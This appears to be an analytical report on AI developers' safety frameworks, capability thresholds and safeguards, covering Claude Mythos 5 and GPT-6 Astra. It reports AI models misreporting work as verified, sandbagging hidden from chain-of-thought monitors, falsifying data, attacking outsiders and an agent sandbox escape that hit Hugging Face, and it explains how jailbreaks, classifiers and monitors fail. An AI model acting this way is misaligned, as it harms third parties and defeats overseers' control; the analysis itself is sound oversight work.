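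Staff then have to interpret the scores. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model in June 2026, two long virology tasks and counted a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81 on the second task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme rewards, and the company did not treat it as a real loss of ability. That interpretation was cautious and probably right, but a company can use the same kind of reasoning to dismiss a high score.

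The frameworks leave room for judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that it has, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research, and the group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

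That judgement determines what the developer must do. At OpenAI, a High rating means that safeguards must be in place before release. A Critical rating means that safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are. Google DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. It considers a model that has reached none of its levels acceptable to develop and release, so if it wrongly places a model in that group, no later step is designed to correct the mistake before release.

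Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it commits only to the plans. The two differ little for CB-1, because the company expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. For more dangerous capabilities, the recommendations go well beyond the plans.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Tests often leave a company unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If it could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

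This changes who has to prove what. Suppose Larkfield's experts see a one-in-five chance that its model can give a novice substantial help. Larkfield would add nothing if the rule covered only models that have probably crossed the threshold, but it must add the safeguards if the rule covers any model for which it can't rule that out. The injured hospitals in a negligence suit, by contrast, must prove their case on the balance of probabilities. A lower standard makes sense for a precaution because unnecessary filters inconvenience some honest biologists, while leaving out necessary ones could help someone start an epidemic.

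Anthropic applied the precautionary rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a package of misuse filters, access controls and security for the weights. Unlike with its earlier models, it could no longer rule out that the model could give people with basic training significant help in making known weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic had made this precaution somewhat easier to take by narrowing the security part of the package so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal the weights.

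OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the agent as High in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used the same trigger for a far more dangerous level, announcing on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It rated Astra Critical in September.

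A drawback of the precautionary trigger is that the company may never find out whether its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as CB-1 unless it has compelling evidence to the contrary. In June 2026, thirteen months after Opus 4, it still could not easily say with full confidence whether a model had passed that threshold. Once the safeguards are on, the company has less need to know, and Anthropic says it may analyse such questions in less detail. But a company that later wants to relax the safeguards would need the answer, as would a court that wants to know how dangerous the model was without them.

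### A trial with novices

Hong and colleagues have provided the most direct evidence on whether AI models from mid-2025 could help novices in a laboratory. In their randomised trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks, some with the models and some without. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with the models and five without completed the sequence, which is far too few to show a difference in either direction.

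Individual tasks gave more data because more people completed at least one. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might also have made success less likely. Small gains per task could compound. If a project needed three tasks in a row and the gain on each were independent, a factor of 1.4 per task would make overall success about 2.7 times as likely. The ends of the interval would give 0.4 and 18 times.

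The trial makes it less plausible that a mid-2025 model could turn most novices into competent virologists. It can't settle whether those models had crossed a threshold, partly because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". If meaningful help were a tripling of success on a typical task, the trial would be fairly strong evidence that the models fell short. If it were an increase of a third, the central estimate would be just above the threshold. A much larger trial would narrow the interval, but it couldn't show whether a model had crossed the threshold unless someone defined that threshold numerically.

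The result is also a reason to be cautious about written tests. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. A model can answer such questions much better than an expert and still be of limited use to someone who has never grown cells. But the trial involved novices and older models, so it has little bearing on whether Mythos 5 could help experienced people.

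### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, although it wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

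Those two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires more than significant help. Anthropic is considering a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, trying to make a new weapon that could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets that team complete every step from design to dissemination without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field.

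A defensive exercise produced the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached this level. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

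With only six teams, the ranking is weak evidence that the generalists were better. If the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. For CB-2, though, it is enough that the specialists had no visible advantage, since the threshold concerns whether a model can replace them. Anthropic takes the result as a sign that access to the model cancelled out the difference in knowledge. That is plausible, but every team had the model, so we can't tell from the exercise how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

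Mythos 5 also scored above the 90th percentile of a group of 57 skilled people at predicting how unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform. Experts who probed it for dangerous help called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for deciding that Mythos 5 still fell short. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an idea that reviewers thought was new, and when it went beyond the literature, people needed expertise to tell its good ideas from speculation. It also had poor strategic judgement. It carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, gave timelines that reviewers made it retract, and underestimated how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe,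 and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic added that AI systems usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best out of a model takes considerable skill.

There are good objections to this reasoning. Anthropic discounts impressive test results because real-world performance tends to lag behind them, while OpenAI treats test results as a minimum because users improve with practice. Both effects are real, but a company assessing a catastrophic risk should worry more about users improving, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Anthropic also expects that better tools and prompting could fix some of the faults its testers found, including invented citations. It had no laboratory validation of the model's designs, so it doesn't know whether they would work, and that uncertainty is as much a reason to worry as to think the model is below the threshold.

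The burden of proof also differs between the two thresholds. Anthropic treats a model as CB-1 when it can't confidently rule that out. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it described this conclusion as much less clear than for earlier models, placed the model near the border, and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. If Anthropic had applied the rule it used for Opus 4, it would have had great difficulty ruling out CB-2.

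Anthropic had also revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release, "to better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025, when it first added a threshold above the one for known weapons, the test was whether a model could substantially uplift the weapons development of a moderately resourced state. A model that can significantly uplift well-resourced attackers sounds very close to that. The newer test is whether the model can replace a scarce expert, and a model can greatly help a team without doing that. The newer test may better describe what keeps such a team from building a weapon, but readers had no finding on whether Mythos 5 met the older one.

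Crossing the CB-2 threshold would have changed less than its name suggests. For models that cross it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of biological work and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. It had already given Fable 5 new filters on advanced biology research. The stricter standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal and misuse the model, is a recommendation to the industry, and version 3 of the RSP had already ended the general promise to pause. But if Anthropic had found that the model crossed CB-2, it would have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met that standard. Anthropic probably did not meet it, since it conceded that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing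 the weights.

Anthropic's verdict is a fair reading of the threshold as written, since no team produced a complete plan. The larger problem is that CB-2 no longer marks where the danger begins. Anthropic itself says that a model below CB-2 can materially increase an expert team's chances of building a new weapon. The company has since repeated the judgement, treating Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in July and placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" in September. For Mythos 5.1, it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

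### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical, but it has proved hard to apply. The company measures progress by multiplying gains together. In its example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and become three times as efficient with it, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

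The company must also decide what to compare the new pace with. Suppose chips become scarce and progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, but AI tools restore it to ninefold. In the terms of the example, AI has doubled the pace of research, but the overall trend has not changed. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to make clear that this case would not cross it, because the company wants to detect when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. The revision fits that purpose, but it also means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold, and that the pace could jump as soon as the shortage eased.

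For Mythos 5, Anthropic saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. The model scored above the long-run trend on the company's index of general ability, but by about as much as Mythos Preview had, so Anthropic saw no further acceleration. It reached the same conclusion from its unpublished internal measures of how much AI speeds up research. Its older automated tests could no longer show whether a doubling had occurred, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

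To decide whether the model could replace its researchers, Anthropic relied mostly on its staff's experience. It also sampled 886 everyday uses and had Claude look for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 of those uses the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case it declared a software release healthy after checking for only one kind of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

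These examples show that nobody should leave Mythos 5 unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about whether it could replace Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic didn't report how often its own engineers make comparable mistakes. A model that errs more often than a person might still do the same job if enough copies checked one another's work. Few people expected Mythos 5 to replace every researcher at Anthropic, so the conclusion that it can't is easy to accept, but this kind of evidence will be less convincing when a model comes close to doing so.

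Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's reasoning. METR tested Mythos 5 and reached conclusions consistent with the company's. Anthropic had also shared some of its unpublished monitoring results for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the company's February 2026 risk report. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and had likewise not crossed the threshold.

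### Vague thresholds and wrong ones

Critics complain that companies can interpret their thresholds as they like and change them when they become inconvenient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" in the level of assurance it offers, and is particularly concerned about the cyber thresholds. The GovAI commentary finds Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth notably vague. A model reaches that level when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, and the commentary notes that outsiders cannot tell which tests would decide this.

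A developer can also remove a threshold, as OpenAI did when it moved persuasion out of its framework. A model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critical review, accepts that society must deal with much of the problem but argues that OpenAI is still responsible for it too.

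The companies can reply that they tried precise rules and the rules failed. Anthropic's first policy required stronger protections once a model reached a set level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later Anthropic concluded that this level did not call for those protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. The first policy also specified how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and required a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and a threshold. Anthropic replaced both rules with general ones, because methods went out of date and nobody could say with confidence how large the margin should be. It argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or set off false alarms.

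This reply is convincing about tests but less so about the dangers themselves. If Larkfield had bound itself for ten years to a gap of two steps among forty students, it would soon have been measuring the wrong thing. But a company can replace an outdated test without changing its mind about how much help to a weapons team is too much. When it does change its mind, as Anthropic did about self-copying models, it should be able to explain why the old threshold was wrong without referring to any model it is about to release.

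There is no evidence that Anthropic reworded CB-2 so that Mythos 5 would not trigger it. But an outsider can't tell whether a change made two weeks before the model's release was an honest correction or a convenient one. When the company releases a model soon after revising a threshold, it could remove most of the doubt by judging the model under both the old and new wording and publishing both verdicts. This would take little extra work, since the tests would be the same.

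## Sufficient safeguards: what must be in place before release

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must have sufficient safeguards before it goes ahead, and it must decide what counts as sufficient. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

On its own, "minimize" would mean making the risk as small as possible, but "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier. The framework sets no maximum probability of disaster and gives no rule for weighing another safeguard against its cost. Suppose Larkfield thinks its safeguards leave a 1-in-500 chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of harm, for an expected loss of $20 million. Another safeguard would cost $5 million and halve the chance. Under Hand's formula, Larkfield should buy it because it avoids $10 million of expected loss. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Larkfield's staff could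 reasonably disagree about whether 1 in 500 is already low enough or far too high.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm. For Astra's cyber abilities, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

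For each route to harm, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, decide how to measure whether each one works, and set the score it must reach. They consider both malicious users and the model itself, which might do damage that nobody asked for. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that they couldn't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that nobody with access would misuse the model. One of these arguments can be enough for a given route. For harm by the model itself, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably follows instructions, or that it has no access to the systems it would need to do harm.

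All this goes into a Safeguards Report, along with any known limitations and an assessment of the residual risk. Until 2025, OpenAI judged its safeguards by retesting the model's dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question scores zero on such a test, but it might still help someone who knows how to get around the refusals.

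The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

The group also considers what other companies have released. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. This is partly reasonable because a filter prevents less harm when a criminal can use another model. However, it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. Hand rejected a similar excuse when he refused to let the tug owners justify their conduct by what other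 tug owners did.

Google DeepMind's wording is about as open to interpretation as OpenAI's. It requires a written safety case showing that the risk is acceptable, but the company decides what is acceptable. Anthropic is more specific in one respect, because it describes the attackers that its protections should withstand, which gives testers someone to imitate. Its ASL-3 security, for instance, had to stop most thieves but not sophisticated insiders. Under the stricter standard for models past CB-2, theft and misuse should be "unlikely", but that standard is only a recommendation and doesn't define "unlikely" numerically.

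### The main safeguards and how they fail

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Attackers use jailbreaks, prompts designed to make the model comply anyway. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Attempts aren't really independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also runs a test that a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

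Misuse classifiers are separate programs that read the conversation and block dangerous answers. Astra's fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model then decides whether a particular answer is too dangerous to send. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the internal activity of the model writing the answer and can pause it partway through. A patient attacker can still split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions or accounts.

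Classifiers also flag honest conversations by mistake. Suppose Larkfield handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious attempts at misuse. A classifier that catches 99% of those attempts and wrongly flags one honest conversation in a thousand would stop 99 attempts and interrupt about 1,000 honest conversations. Larkfield could make the classifier strict enough to catch the last attempt, but it might then interrupt ten times as many honest conversations.

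Companies stack these layers hoping one will catch what another misses. If refusals fail one time in ten and the classifier also misses one in ten, only one attempt in a hundred gets past both, as long as the failures are unrelated. If the same disguise gets past both, close to one attempt in ten still succeeds. OpenAI therefore trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers.

Account checks assess the user rather than the request. OpenAI verifies the identity of people who want advanced cyber help, applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, and bans some users. These checks fail when a criminal steals a trusted account, an approved customer goes beyond the approved purpose, or a banned user returns under another name.

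Monitoring for misalignment is meant to catch harm that the user didn't ask for, such as an agent deleting files or using a password it happened to find. OpenAI's monitor reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The monitor can pause a task, but because it runs while the model works, OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the pause. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. Through one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, the monitor can sometimes raise an alert but can't link a series of requests or pause the task automatically.

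All of these safeguards work only while the company itself runs the model. Someone who steals the weights can escape all of them by retraining the model to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore requires encryption, strict limits on staff access, continuous monitoring and outside security audits for models at the High level. These protections are harder for outsiders to judge than any others, because publishing the details would help thieves.

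### The Astra decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company had paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later.

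A model counts as Critical only if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given just a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, it failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also tested whether Astra could attack widely used software without advice. After 29 hours, it had found unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack, though on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official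 release took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system are also weak evidence for "many" hardened systems. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it chose the more cautious reading.

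The Critical rating exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, which describes a standard for High safeguards in some detail but had none for Critical safeguards when Astra arrived. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified what Critical safeguards must achieve. OpenAI did pause some training and write new requirements in August, and it may well have an internal standard, but outsiders haven't seen one and so can't use it to check Astra's safeguards.

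OpenAI nevertheless concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The company had strengthened the model's refusals, its classifiers and its extra controls on risky accounts, and had extended its internal misalignment monitoring to customers. It had encrypted the stored copies of the model and tightened staff access to them. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

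### The risks OpenAI says remain

OpenAI said openly that any model of this type probably has a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of request without being redesigned. It aims only to make such a jailbreak slow and expensive to find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also warned that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

This is serious because the monitor relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which Astra can control. When testers told the model how to write its reasoning, it complied in 60.9% of moderate-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, they asked it a history question and told it to think about something else. It described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

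OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of these cases, though it had caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly trying to underperform. Undetected underperformance would undermine the capability tests as well as the safeguards, since a model that hides an ability can appear to be below a threshold.

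Monitors did much better when they could also see what Astra did. In a test where OpenAI told the model to break into a forbidden system, a monitor with the full record caught every successful break-in. Astra also failed to hide reasoning that it needed for hard problems. So monitors seem mainly to miss misbehaviour that looks innocent from the outside and takes little thought, such as deliberately answering a question wrongly.

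OpenAI went ahead because Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed more often than Sol's that it suspected a test, but Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded those cases. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting but off-limits target nearby. Sol went after the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

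These results are encouraging, but as monitoring gets weaker, the case for release depends more on evidence that the model behaves well, and that evidence comes from tests the model may recognise. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

### What outside testers found

Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which required it to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the work well. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with building attacks. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place, but these discoveries suggest that the four companies' failure is only modest evidence that no others exist.

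SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place, using requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. The 17.1% of requests that Astra did not refuse may overstate how often it gave dangerous help, because some of its answers may have been of little use to an attacker.

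Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo had only three days for testing, and in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

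The most troubling results came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the exercise. It sometimes invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project so that the developers would trust it and later accept malicious code. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, but a customer has to think of including that instruction.

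These attacks are surprising because Astra never went after the forbidden target in OpenAI's own test. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's improvements work best in situations like those it had in mind. It designed its test after the Hugging Face attack, whereas the institute's exercise presented a different temptation.

### What a test without safeguards can tell us

OpenAI ran its test with the forbidden target without its production safeguards, and warns that the results don't describe normal use. The institute's 12% is also not an estimate of how often Astra attacks strangers when customers use it, because most customers never give it a hacking exercise, and the classifiers and the monitor may intervene for those who do. Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The institute couldn't tell how much this mattered, and noted that other companies' models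 had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

Results like these do show how much a model's safety may depend on the safeguards around it. If Astra started such an attack in 12% of runs, and the safeguards stopped 95% of the attacks in time, attacks would still get past them in about 0.6% of runs in that situation. This assumes the safeguards would spot these attacks as well as any others, but helpful contributions to a software project are hard to recognise as the start of an attack.

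Some people use models without all the safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI was testing its models without production safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. That is some comfort to customers, but it also shows that how a model behaves without safeguards matters. OpenAI also removes some cyber filters for approved security professionals, so a test with the classifiers off is much closer to the product they use.

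### Different safeguards for different customers

A company can sell one model with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as it did with version 5 of both in June. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, which had two tiers by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

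| Access | Model in August 2026 | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | Refusal training and system-level filters |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | No system-level cyber filters, but the model still refuses some requests |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | A separate model trained to refuse less |

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes Blue as a tier for finding flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs. Red is for people who need to build attacks, for example to prove that a flaw is dangerous. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue for most defenders.

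Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited with ordinary access, and 92% with Blue access. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

On 5 November, OpenAI went further and released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. The broadcaster CNA reported that OpenAI rated the model Critical and planned to offer it to all approved Red customers within weeks. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.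 At that price, defenders could repair much old software, but a criminal with the same access could also build many working attacks.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that it did so 99.93% of the time on OpenAI's test with the forbidden target, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Failures therefore fell from about 55 per thousand attempts to fewer than one. However, OpenAI's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, so the model may do better on this test than in less similar situations. The company also added identity checks, limits on which internet addresses can use the riskiest tools, and continuous monitoring.

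### Does limiting access satisfy the commitment?

OpenAI's framework accepts the trustworthiness of customers as one way to show that the risk of misuse is sufficiently small. A power company's security team, for example, is much less likely to launch an attack than an anonymous member of the public. But checking customers does not stop a model from attacking outsiders on its own initiative. To manage that risk, OpenAI still needs the model to behave well and needs good monitoring, especially when it has removed some of the filters.

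The risk also grows with the number of customers who have access. Suppose each approved customer has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing control of its account to a criminal. The chance that this happens to at least one customer in a year is about 2% with 20 customers and 95% with 3,000, even if the company checks each one just as carefully. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in the terms of release means the old Safeguards Report no longer applies. Going from a few testers to every approved customer seems to be such a change, so a company should not rely on the assessment it made for the small group.

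Limits also hinder security work. Axios reported in August that the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue leaves them worse off than attackers, who can strip the protections from a model with published weights. OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will block some legitimate work. If the models available to attackers are nearly as good, keeping a better one from defenders could increase the total harm. But Astra's results against real software suggest that it is well ahead of those models, and if it is, a gradual release gives defenders time to make repairs before attackers catch up. This is a good reason to widen access quickly to people who maintain important software, but a weaker reason to widen it to everyone who claims to be a defender.

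### A company that marks its own test

The obvious objection is that OpenAI wrote the test for sufficient safeguards, chose the measurements, and announced that Astra had passed. It also had a product to sell and faced competition. OpenAI could follow every step of its procedure and still accept a risk that the people exposed to that risk would reject.

The companies have a reasonable case, up to a point, for judging their own safeguards. They know their models best, and publishing every detail of their safeguards would help attackers, which is why OpenAI released only a summary of its Safeguards Report. OpenAI also let outsiders test Astra and published the UK institute's unwelcome findings in its own system card. Nor does it always decide to go ahead. It delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

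But OpenAI alone decided whether the outsiders' evidence was good enough. It also didn't publish the minimum score that its procedure requires for each safeguard. Secrecy is a poor excuse, because these scores would tell an attacker almost nothing about how to get around the safeguards. Without them, we can't tell whether the release would have been delayed if Astra had refused 85% of the cyber jailbreaks instead of 91.5%.

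## Care before release: training, testing and internal use

Most of the safeguards OpenAI built for Astra protect the public once customers can use the model, but a model can do harm before then. During training, it may run programs and use online tools. During testing, the company often switches off the model's refusals to find out what it can do. Staff may then give it access to the company's code, messages and servers. A promise to have safeguards ready by release day doesn't cover any of these stages, or any model the company doesn't plan to release.

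The gap mattered less when models only wrote text. If Larkfield's first model gave a dangerous answer in a test, only the tester saw it. An agent is a model that works through long tasks by running programs and using other software. It can act on strangers' computers, so the test itself can harm someone.

### What the frameworks required before release

OpenAI's April 2025 framework closes part of the gap. For cyberattack, it requires the following:

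| Stage | Model rated High | Model rated Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls, such as isolated systems and limits on staff access | Safeguards and security to a Critical standard, with a halt until OpenAI has specified that standard |
| Large-scale use inside the company | Also safeguards against misalignment | The same |
| Public release | Also safeguards against misuse | The same |

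OpenAI says it singled out cyberattack for a rule on internal use because a model that can get past monitoring or a sandbox (an isolated computer meant to confine it) could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Neither biology nor AI research has such a rule at the High level, although a model that speeds up AI research would be used in the company's own laboratory.

The framework also covers major agents used only by staff, if they substantially advance the frontier. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company promises to assess a version of it at that stage. In both cases, OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

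Anthropic's RSP requires a periodic Risk Report on the overall risk from the company's models. Because the report isn't tied to one release, it can cover models that are still in training or that only staff use. But a periodic report comes too slowly to stop a test that is already going wrong. Anthropic once made a stronger promise, to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. It rolled that promise back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

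### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. They broke out of this isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software.

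*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so the research model did nearly all of it.

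OpenAI's technical report also gives the dates on which its staff could have intervened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the internal service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
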